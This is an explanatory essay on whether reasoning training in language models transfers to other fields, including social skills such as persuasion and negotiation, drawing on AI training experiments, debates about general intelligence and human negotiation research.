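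The two copies did about equally well at mathematics, but imitation made the model worse at four of the other six tasks, while reinforcement learning made it better at all six, though only barely at following instructions. A model trained by imitation has to copy everything about another model's writing, including habits unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model could already produce, so it is less likely to change the model's other abilities. Huan and colleagues found that the model's next-word predictions had indeed changed less after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

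Some of these gains may be less impressive than they look, because they may come partly from learning the answer format. Before post-training, a model often fails to answer in the form a test requires, and practice on any questions can fix that. This may account for part of the jump in planning, from 10.7% to 65.4%.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, found much less transfer. They compared 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the fields they trained in and lost 3.19 in other fields, though the change in other fields ranged from a loss of 28 points to a gain of 24. Because the models had trained in different ways, Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which three copies of one small model each trained on 40,000 problems of a single kind. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics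 and programming but got worse on a group of tests that included law, finance and medicine.

Hu and colleagues think that training carries over when two fields involve similar reasoning. Mathematics and programming both proceed by exact steps, whereas a legal question may depend on how one reads an ambiguous document. But training on a mixture of less structured subjects made the third copy worse even on the kinds of questions it had practised, so that decline must have had a cause other than a mismatch between fields.

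The choice of starting model probably explains part of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. The small model had already learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger one, so it may have had fewer easy gains left. When Hu and colleagues started from a different model, training on mathematics raised scores in other fields slightly, by 1.41 points. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that training on mathematics often made models worse even at programming.

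### Why does mathematics benefit from almost any training?

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained copies of a small model, each on 5,000 problems from one of four fields. The problems in one field, logic, were about an island where some people always tell the truth and the rest always lie. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
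|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. But only training on logic problems made it good at logic, and only training on puzzles made it much better at puzzles.

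Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training, so training on any kind of reasoning could help it use what it had learned. It had probably seen far fewer logic problems and puzzles, and had to learn those from scratch. If this is right, the apparent transfer to mathematics is mostly better use of what the model learned in pre-training.

The order of training mattered too. A copy trained on science and then on mathematics scored 25% in science, down from 38% before the mathematics training. A copy trained in the opposite order scored 41% in science.

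On this account, whether reasoning practice would make a model more persuasive depends on what the model has already learned about persuasion. Its training text is full of arguments, advertisements and advice on selling, but much less of it shows which argument changed whose mind. The model might therefore know much more about writing a persuasive essay than about choosing what to tell a particular person.

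### Do any of these gains extend to social skills?

None of the tests used by Huan, Hu, Yang and their colleagues involved another person with aims of their own. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Where and What to Reward?*, which included tests of conversation where another model judges whose answers are better. They trained one copy of a small model on mathematics and rewarded correct answers. They gave a second copy the same amount of training on ordinary user requests, with rewards from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer.

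| | Mathematics and science | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39 | 51 | 15 |
| Trained on mathematics | 45 | 72 | 47 |
| Trained on conversation | 46 | 69 | 70 |

Training on conversation improved performance in mathematics and science as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics, however, improved conversation a little under 60% as much as training on conversation did.

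Training on more questions with checkable answers didn't close the gap. Another model trained on 230,000 such questions across many subjects, 46 times as many as Yin and colleagues used. It scored 48 in conversation, almost the same as the copy trained on mathematics. This supports the argument from scarce data, at least for small models, because even far more training on checkable answers didn't seem to replace training on what people like. But giving answers that people like is a different skill from changing their minds.

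Reasoning models also provide indirect evidence, because they learn to reason largely from mathematics and programming. *To Think or Not To Think* (2026) compares them with other models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. The reasoning models were not consistently better, and limiting how long they reasoned improved their scores. *PerSo* (2026) uses real arguments from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Reasoning helped models infer people's emotions but helped little in judging their beliefs and intentions or how persuasive the arguments were. So skill at long chains of reasoning doesn't automatically make a model better at understanding people.

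Researchers have also trained models directly on theory of mind, using questions such as where Anna will look for her keys if Ben moved them while she was out. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025), a model improved greatly on the tests it practised but not at all on new ones. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely reason. Four of eight popular question sets had shortcuts that let a model answer without considering anyone's beliefs. On one set, a rule based on where the object was when a certain character left gave the right answer 95% of the time.

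Practice on questions with shortcuts can lower performance on other tests. After training on one flawed set, a small model improved from 49.5% to over 93% on that set but fell from 38.5% to below 33% on another. When Zhong and colleagues used questions without obvious shortcuts, practice did improve performance on unfamiliar tests. Training in understanding people can therefore carry over to other tests, but only if the training questions require that understanding.

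Training on bargaining games has had similar results. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small model on six tasks, including haggling over second-hand goods, agreeing the terms of a job and arranging a meeting. Training on one task improved performance on others with the same structure. One task in which the two sides settled several issues at once helped with nearly all the rest, while tasks unlike any of the others helped with none. Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected much the same, because tasks with the same structure can call for the same tactics. The two tasks about agreeing a price, for example, both reward a low opening offer and slow concessions.

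Other experiments have trained models on games against other models and found that they got better at mathematics. *MARO* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used murder mysteries in which one character hides their guilt and the others question one another. *SPIRAL* (2025) used noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to invent 26 more games. A small model's average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after it was trained to imitate a larger model playing these games, and to 64.9% after it then played against itself. Training it to imitate the larger model on the same amount of ordinary reasoning problems instead raised its score to 60.8%. The more kinds of game the model practised, the more its reasoning improved.

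Varied training seems to help models, much as it may help schoolchildren. These experiments show that games, some of them social, can teach reasoning, but not that reasoning teaches social skill. The results of Yin, Yang and their colleagues give reason to doubt that transfer works equally well in both directions.

### What happened when Moonshot left out the hacking data?

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released the model Kimi K3.1 Pro in its apps and planned to publish its weights (the model's adjustable numbers) by 4 November for anyone to download. To limit misuse, Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. It also trained a version with the material left in, so comparing the two shows how much difference the material made. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's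 test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cyberattack material | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the material | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still kept 83% of the improvement over its predecessor. The 83% figure may overstate how well it did without the material, because scores have less room to rise as they approach 100%. Epoch AI's formula for expected scores, given earlier, corrects for this. On Epoch's scale of capability, the model kept about 73% of the improvement.

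The most obvious explanation, though not the only one, is that general capability can replace most field-specific training. If it can do so in hacking, perhaps it can in persuasion too.

First, the model's earlier training may have included a lot about hacking. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Leaving such material out of the new training would not erase what K3 had already learned. The extra practice may have helped the model use this knowledge, just as practice at logic seems to have helped Yang and colleagues' model use the mathematics it had already learned.

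Second, hacking is close to ordinary programming. Finding a mistake that crashes a program is much the same work as finding one that lets an intruder in. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot preserved the model's general programming skills, so the result may be near transfer.

Third, Maier reports that K3.1 Pro received much more reinforcement learning than K3, on hundreds of kinds of tasks. The gain might come from a few of these that are useful for hacking, such as operating a computer for a long time without losing track. That would be transfer from several related skills, which might not occur between unrelated ones.

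A better test would start from a model that had never read about hacking, but repeating the pre-training to make one would be very expensive. For now, the Kimi result shows that a model can become much better at a task without further training aimed at it, provided it has some relevant knowledge and plenty of practice at related work.

How much persuasion gains from training in other fields depends largely on whether developers can cheaply train AI on related work. If persuasion consists mostly of finding relevant facts and explaining them clearly, practice at research and writing might improve it, as practice at programming improved hacking. If it depends more on winning a stranger's trust or noticing what they are reluctant to admit, the Kimi result is little evidence of how other training would affect it.

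### Why can developers train some skills faster than others?

Reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt a model makes. In each training run, Yin and colleagues scored about 61,000 answers in roughly three hours on a single machine with eight processors. The large persuasion experiment described near the start needed a different person for each of its 76,977 conversations.

If each participant cost $3, scoring 61,000 conversations would cost $183,000. A big AI company could easily afford that once, but developers usually train a model many times, with different settings, before they find a method that works. Each new attempt at training for persuasion needs another group of participants, whereas training for mathematics needs only more computing time.

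The model also learns less from a conversation than from a mathematics problem. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the model tried each problem eight times. If three attempts were right, training strengthened whatever led to those three and weakened whatever led to the other five. Since all eight started from the same problem, any difference in the results came from the attempts.

Nobody can hear eight opening arguments as if each were the first. A developer could try each argument on a different person, but some people are much easier to persuade than others. The best argument might fail because it went to the most stubborn person, and the model would learn to avoid it. With enough people these differences average out, but that takes many more conversations.

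Even automatic checks vary in quality. A program can usually verify the answer to a mathematics problem with certainty, but it checks software by running a limited set of tests, which some faulty code passes and some good code fails. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning brought smaller gains in programming than in mathematics. The theory-of-mind questions with shortcuts were worse still, because the model learned the wrong thing even though the program checked each answer perfectly.

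How easy a social skill is to train therefore depends on how easily a program can measure success. In Hua and colleagues' bargaining tasks, each side's preferences are specified in advance, so the program can score any deal at once. For the house in the earlier example, where the buyer would pay up to $500,000 and the seller would accept $480,000, a price of $485,000 gives the buyer three-quarters of the possible gain and a score of 0.75. There is no such formula for measuring how far someone has changed their mind about immigration.

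After this training, the six copies scored an average of 0.62 out of 1 on their own tasks, up from 0.39 and level with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1. The newer GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 without this training, so a more capable general model could still beat a small specialist. These scores don't measure how well the models would bargain with people, who may be less predictable or walk away because they feel insulted.

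Developers can spend less on human feedback by reusing it. Yin and colleagues used a reward model that had already learned from a large collection of human preferences, so they didn't ask anyone to rate their own model's answers. In principle, someone could train a similar model to predict who will change their mind and let a persuader practise on it. But with enough practice, the persuader may find arguments that the predictor rates highly but that don't persuade people. To correct this, the developer would occasionally have to go back to real conversations.

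A reward model also doesn't remove the delay in measuring lasting changes of mind. If a developer wants to know whether people still agree a month later, each new round of human data takes at least a month to collect, however much computing power the developer has.

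## Can any mind be general?

Training a language model in one field can improve it in others, but how much depends on what the fields have in common. Some researchers think this is true of every mind, and that people are wrong to regard their own intelligence as general. The best known is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In The Information Bottleneck's *EP20*, a podcast episode from December 2025, he said that general intelligence does not exist. People feel general, he said, but "it's simply an illusion", as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports.

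### The no-free-lunch theorem

Critics of general intelligence often cite the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved a version about learning in 1996, and *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved one about searching for the best option.

A small example shows how the learning version works. A walker has tried berries from three bushes, all of them sweet, and must guess whether the berries on each of two more bushes are sweet or bitter. The table gives the number of correct guesses for three strategies.

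| The last two bushes | Guess sweet for both | Guess bitter for both | Guess sweet, then bitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet, sweet | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sweet, bitter | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bitter, sweet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bitter, bitter | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every strategy gets one guess right on average, the same as tossing a coin. Even the cleverest strategy does no better than a coin on average, however many bushes there are.

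But the average counts all four possibilities equally. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that this amounts to assuming we can learn nothing about unseen cases from the ones we have seen. In a real wood, neighbouring bushes are often of the same kind. Suppose there is a 70% chance that both remaining bushes are sweet and a 10% chance of each of the other three possibilities. Guessing sweet for both then gets 1.6 right on average, compared with 0.4 for guessing bitter for both.

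The search version has a similar limitation. Walking uphill is usually a good way to look for the highest point in a landscape, because neighbouring spots have similar heights. If every way of shuffling the heights were equally likely, walking uphill would be no better than checking spots at random. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that all search methods do equally well on a set of equally likely problems only if the set includes every shuffled version of each problem. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to include them all.

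Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real problems from very different fields share a kind of order. They measure order by how far a computer can compress the data. If coin tosses decided every label in a dataset, the chance of shortening the list of labels by ten bits or more would be at most 1 in 512. Real data usually compress well. The researchers also turned tables of figures, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to a network designed for photographs. The network still learned patterns that held for new cases.

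Wolpert accepts that the real world is not like the average in the theorem. But in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he warns that this alone doesn't tell us which learner to use, because a learner has to suit the regularities that the world happens to have. He imagines two scientists, one who always adopts the method that has predicted best so far and one who always adopts the method that has predicted worst. They do equally well when averaged over all possible worlds, but no scientist would choose the second policy, because we all assume that past success is a guide to future success in our world.

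The theorem therefore rules out a mind that beats guessing when averaged over all conceivable problems, but a mind could still be good at everything people care about if those things have enough in common.

### Two definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or world in which an agent acts and receives rewards. Their formula is

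Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

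Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58, but hardly anyone would call 58 the intelligent answer. Preferring simplicity is still an assumption about the world, and *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects it as a basis for defining intelligence.

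Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess. A crude program that just records which actions have brought rewards would score higher. AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run, would get the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter don't know how well people would do, and suggest that we may not score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from our senses. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

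In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) objects to measuring skill at all, because a developer can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

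Chollet instead defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Each task in the chosen range contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is the share of the task's solution that the system had at the start. Experience is the relevant information the system receives during practice, including any repeats a slow learner needs. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution found in neither the system's prior knowledge nor the simplest program that succeeds during practice.

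Suppose two systems each start with 0.1 of the solution to a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both reach a skill of 0.8. The quick learner needs 0.4 of experience, so its score is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 0.8. The slow one needs 1.9, so its score is 0.2, although both are now equally good at the task.

A system can score high on one definition and low on the other. Imagine a program that stores a good strategy for each of the billion simplest environments and can quickly recognise which one it is in. Its universal intelligence would be high, because Legg and Hutter count only results. By Chollet's measure it would score close to zero in those environments, because it would have almost nothing left to learn. A system that masters any new visual puzzle from three examples but cannot do tasks without pictures would score very well by Chollet's measure if the chosen tasks were visual puzzles,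 but its universal intelligence would be low.

The choice of tasks therefore matters a great deal. Chollet built the ARC-AGI benchmarks from abstract puzzles that are easy for people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a high score on them may show an aptitude for that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

### Is human generality an illusion?

LeCun's favourite example is chess, which he says people are terrible at because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He and three co-authors develop the point in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that beats him. In their view, evolution made people good at what mattered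 for survival, and we don't notice how much else we can't do.

Chollet, who also thinks people are general only in a limited sense, gives better examples. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than someone who always goes to the farthest remaining point. They can solve navigation puzzles in two dimensions and, less well, in three, but are practically helpless in four. The longest-route and four-dimensional problems have plenty of structure, so the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't explain why people do badly on them.

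Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines, meaning that they resemble an idealised computer that can run any program. He argued that such a system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

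Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are neither universal nor general. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, they write, our limited time, memory and attention let us handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Appealing to Turing machines does little to show that a mind is general. A person with a pencil could carry out a chess program by hand and beat Magnus Carlsen, but if each move took a billion steps, at one step a second, a single move would take more than 30 years. An old laptop with enough memory can also run any program, and nobody thinks that makes it intelligent. A machine that can run any program may never find the right one.

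Hassabis's point about inventing chess is stronger. People can design aircraft, though their ancestors never needed to do so to survive, so abilities that evolved for other purposes must be useful far beyond them. Nearly all possible problems are like the berries in the table, with no pattern to find, so failing to solve them doesn't show that a mind lacks an ability. The fraction of possible problems that people can solve is therefore a poor measure of generality.

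### Should we judge AI by how fast it learns?

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of artificial general intelligence. Such a system could learn to outdo people at anything they can do, and also learn useful tasks that people can't do. Researchers would measure progress by how quickly the system learns new skills.

Much of the disagreement with Hassabis is about the word "general", since most people would call a system general if it could learn to beat humans at everything humans do. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the word matters because a misleading name for a field's goal encourages researchers to imitate people when machines could do other things better.

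Goldfeder and colleagues' measure also needs a list of tasks. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to learning as well as performance, so no system learns faster than another when averaged over every possible task. They avoid this problem by counting only useful tasks, but they don't define "useful". Chollet's approach is similar, but he would choose tasks that matter to people and measure systems against human performance.

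They also argue that specialists will beat generalists, because a system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. They think different AIs should handle protein folding and laundry folding. In a discussion published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, LeCun notes that the models that work well for proteins are specialised, though researchers hope for more generic ones.

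But the energy argument holds only if work on one task is wasted on the others. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they compete. A larger generalist can also beat smaller specialists, as GPT-5.5 did in the bargaining experiments described earlier.

### What does this mean for persuasion and negotiation?

LeCun and Hassabis disagree mainly about tasks far from ordinary human life, whereas persuading someone and agreeing a price are ordinary human tasks. We can't infer from either position whether a model that is good at mathematics will also be persuasive. A machine might acquire every human skill even if the human mind is a bundle of specialised skills, and it might still need a lot of practice with people even if the human mind is general.

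If, as LeCun argues, evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, and getting on with others mattered more than chess, the best human persuaders may be closer to the limit of what is possible in persuasion than Carlsen is in chess. This is only a guess, because skills that worked on a small band of hunter-gatherers may be far from the best possible in a written argument about tax policy.

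The theorem may not even apply to some kinds of practice at negotiation. Wolpert mentions exceptions in co-evolution, where competitors improve by playing against one another. In these cases, some methods are better than others without any assumptions about the problem.

Chollet's definition is more relevant. He thinks people are born expecting some things to be agents with goals, and perhaps born with some intuition about what others think. A system without this knowledge would need more experience to reach the same skill. A language model may pick up a substitute from human writing. Chollet wouldn't count that as intelligence, but the model could be just as persuasive.

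His distinction between skill and efficiency matters most when practice is expensive. A game-playing program can make up for learning slowly by playing for 45,000 years in simulation. Paying people $15 an hour to argue with a model for that long would cost about $6 billion. A model that learns mathematics in a few days may have needed millions of attempts. To predict how easily it could learn to persuade people, we would need to know how much it learns from each conversation, not how many days it trains.

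## What makes a good negotiator?

When a buyer and seller haggle over the price of a house, every dollar one gains comes from the other. Researchers call this distributive bargaining. Many negotiations also allow integrative bargaining, in which the two sides find trades that make both better off.

Suppose the buyer and the seller have agreed on a price but still have to settle the moving date and who keeps the furniture. The buyer cares much more about moving in early than about the furniture, so getting her way is worth 80 points to her on the date and 20 on the furniture. The seller cares much more about keeping the furniture than about when he leaves, so his values are reversed.

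| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer gets her way on both | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| They meet halfway on both | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| The seller chooses the date and the buyer keeps the furniture | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| The buyer chooses the date and the seller keeps the furniture | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Meeting halfway leaves each of them 30 points worse off than the best trade, even though it seems fair. They could easily miss that trade because neither can see the other's points. People often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. Also, if a buyer admits that the date matters most to her, the seller may charge her for it.

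The buyer and seller still compete after they find the trade. If the buyer then talks the seller into giving up half the furniture, she gains 10 points and he loses 40.

### Are some people consistently better at it?

One good deal may be luck, so researchers have people negotiate several times with different partners. The Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes a 2008 study in which Hillary Elfenbein and colleagues put nearly 150 business students into groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with everyone else in their group, with a new exercise each time, such as a merger or the sale of a car. Consistent differences between individuals explained 46% of the variation in their scores.

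That is a lot, but it may not all be bargaining skill. The figure reflects both how each person behaved and how counterparts reacted to them, and some people may get good deals because others are nice to them.

Elfenbein's later work with twins gave a less impressive result for individual skill. A person's results also depend on whom they face. Ana might do well against Ben because his bluster doesn't bother her, yet do badly against Chloe. Ideally, researchers would measure such effects by having the same two people repeat a negotiation, but the people would remember the first one, so the researchers used twins as stand-ins. WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018) explains that they recruited 124 pairs at a twins' festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, and had them buy and sell imaginary furniture in two tents. Whenever two people negotiated in one tent, their twins negotiated with each other in the other.

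Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018) report in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* that who was paired with whom explained more of the variation in economic results than individual differences did. For how people felt about the negotiation, individual differences mattered more than twice as much as the pairing. One reason individuals mattered more among the students may be that the students could also score by finding trades, while the twins were dividing a fixed sum.

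People's behaviour, at least, is fairly stable. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft, 2023), negotiators in groups of four tended to behave the same way with each partner.

### Does intelligence help?

In *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, Barry and Friedman (1998) tested graduate management students in both kinds of bargaining. They used scores on the GMAT, an entrance test for business schools, as a measure of general ability.

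In the first experiment, 184 pairs haggled over the price of an industrial product. Sellers could accept no less than $10 a unit, and buyers could pay no more than $35. The correlation between ability and the negotiator's gain was 0.09 for buyers and 0.02 for sellers, and both could easily be due to chance.

In their second experiment, 49 pairs negotiated a contract clause between the developer of a shopping mall and a store that wanted freedom to change or sublet its space. The pairs had to invent the terms themselves, and two doctoral students rated the results. This time, the two negotiators' combined ability correlated at 0.40 with the total value of their agreement and at 0.50 with how fully it served both sides' interests. One clever negotiator seemed to be enough to improve a deal, though pairs with two high scorers did best. But Barry and Friedman had complete data for only 38 pairs,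 so the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7.

The students averaged about 600 on a test with an overall average of about 500, so range restriction may have weakened these correlations. Range restriction doesn't explain the difference between the experiments, since both used the same kind of student.

Correlations also understate the importance of ability in any contest between two people. Suppose the price depended only on the gap in intelligence between the two negotiators. A negotiator's own intelligence would still explain only half the variance in their results, because the opponent's would explain the other half. The highest possible correlation would be about 0.71 rather than 1, though 0.09 and 0.02 are tiny even by that standard.

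Clever negotiators may not keep the extra value they create. In the mall exercise, the developer's ability correlated at 0.50 with the deal's value to the store and at −0.26 with its value to the developer, though the negative figure could be due to chance. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, the most intelligent business students in the 2008 study also created more value than others but claimed slightly less of it, so intelligence made no significant difference to their overall performance. Creative students found more trades but did not get better scores.

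Intelligence might help more with prices outside the laboratory. Barry and Friedman told every negotiator their own limit, which left little to work out. A real buyer has to find out what similar houses sell for and how soon the seller needs the money. Similarly, conscientious people did no better on price in Barry and Friedman's study, but they planned more and claimed more value in Jang, Bottom and Elfenbein's *From Preparation to Performance*, which used a complex exercise that required a lot of planning.

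Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) combined many studies in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence* and found that general ability predicted negotiation outcomes, contrary to a long-standing view among researchers that individual differences hardly matter. The effects of individual differences were stronger in real settings than in laboratories.

In Barry and Friedman's experiment, people who aimed for a better price gained more, with correlations of 0.57 for buyers and 0.60 for sellers. These correlations may be too high, because people reported their targets after the negotiation and may have adjusted them in hindsight. Outgoing buyers did worse than reserved ones (a correlation of −0.26), apparently because the seller's opening price influenced them more. Being outgoing or agreeable made less difference to how people responded to an opening offer when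 they had ambitious targets.

### Is reading people a separate ability?

If raw intelligence does little to increase a negotiator's own share, perhaps what matters is noticing emotional cues, such as the other side going quiet. Psychologists study this skill as part of emotional intelligence, which they usually divide into recognising emotions, using them to think, understanding their causes and managing them.

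The MSCEIT, the most widely used test of emotional intelligence, has no independent standard for which answers are right, so it gives the most points for the most popular ones. In one part, people rate how much of five emotions each of four faces shows. The most popular answer is "not at all" for 15 of the 20 ratings, so people can score well by seeing no emotion. The test is also poor at distinguishing very perceptive people from fairly perceptive ones, because the fairly perceptive are likely to agree with the majority more often.

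Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017), in *Sense and sensibility*, used it alongside a newer test with 83 short video clips of actors expressing 14 emotions. An answer is correct if it names the emotion the actor was trying to express. They also gave 130 people in Switzerland a 20-minute reasoning test and had them negotiate a job contract in pairs, as recruiter and employee. The two sides wanted opposite things on two of the contract's eight issues, wanted the same thing without knowing it on another two, and could trade on the other four. Participants earned between 9 and 32 Swiss francs extra, depending on their points.

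Reasoning ability was unrelated to how much a pair earned together or how much either person earned. Pairs earned more together when the recruiter was good at recognising emotions, especially if both people were women. Most of the gain went to the employee, but these recruiters didn't earn less than other recruiters, and employees liked them better.

The result for reasoning conflicts with four earlier studies, including Barry and Friedman's, which all found that more intelligent pairs made better joint deals. Schlegel and colleagues' sample was too small to detect a weak effect reliably. They also gave people a fixed set of options, whereas the mall negotiators had to invent their own, a task where intelligence probably helps more.

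Schlegel and colleagues' findings about emotion need confirmation too. They tested several abilities in two roles and looked for differences between men and women, and with so many comparisons some will look significant by chance. The employee's skill at recognising emotions did not raise the joint total. They think this is because recruiters tend to lead the conversation, but they offered that explanation after seeing the results.

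In an earlier study, *Reading your counterpart*, Elfenbein, Foo and colleagues found that people in Singapore who were better at recognising facial expressions got better results when they played the seller. There were signs that they kept some of the gain for themselves. The participants were business students on a management course, who may have cared more about winning. So recognising emotions may show a negotiator what the other person wants, while the negotiator's motives determine how they use that information.

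Reading people is related to general ability but is not the same thing. Schlegel and colleagues found low to moderate positive correlations between the reasoning test and both tests of emotional intelligence. In 2014 Carolyn MacCann and colleagues proposed that emotional intelligence is one of the broad abilities just below *g* in Carroll's hierarchy, alongside fluid and crystallised ability. On that view, clever people are more likely than average to be good at reading others, but many will be bad at it.

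The positive correlations are some evidence against Gardner's view, because they suggest that interpersonal intelligence isn't completely independent. But if Schlegel and colleagues are right, the part of emotional skill that general ability doesn't explain is useful in negotiations.

### What do experience and training add?

According to the review *Individual Differences in Negotiation*, the strongest and most reliable predictors of performance are also the easiest to change. People do better if they expect to do well and feel comfortable negotiating. People who believe negotiators can improve also do better than those who think the skill is innate.

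People who have negotiated well in the past have good reason to expect success and feel comfortable, so their skill may have come before their confidence. A confidence course therefore might not make people better negotiators. Skill may also lead people to set ambitious targets, but a teacher could test whether the targets themselves help by telling half a class to aim high and comparing the two halves' results.

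The effect of experience is just as hard to determine. Negotiators get poor feedback, so practice alone may not teach them much, but intelligent people may learn more from it. Schlegel and colleagues suggest this as one reason they found no effect of intelligence. Their participants negotiated only once, whereas the business students in the 2008 study had several rounds to work out what succeeds.

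Teachers also disagree about what counts as negotiating well, and *In Search of Master Negotiators* (2023) gives this as a reason why it is hard to tell which teaching methods work best. In the example of the date and the furniture, a buyer who wins both issues gets all 100 of the points earned by the two sides, while a buyer who finds the best trade gets 80 of 160. A course that taught buyers to win both issues would look excellent if the examiner counted only the buyer's points and terrible if the examiner counted both sides' points. Winning both issues may also be worse for the buyer in the long run, because a seller who felt robbed is unlikely to deal with her again.

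### Do more capable AI models get better deals?

AI agents can negotiate far more often than people, and researchers can score every deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with one another. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to rate each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warmth was very important for success. Dominance helped agents get a larger share when they reached a deal, but had no significant effect on other outcomes.

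This is much like the advice people get to be friendly and still ask for a lot. Language models learned to converse from human writing, so they may respond to warmth as the people in it do. Because the competition compared instructions, it provides little evidence about whether a more capable model would have won with the same ones.

Anthropic tried a more direct comparison with real goods in *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace for employees at its San Francisco office. The project was partly meant to test whether stronger models would have an advantage. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then did all the bargaining.

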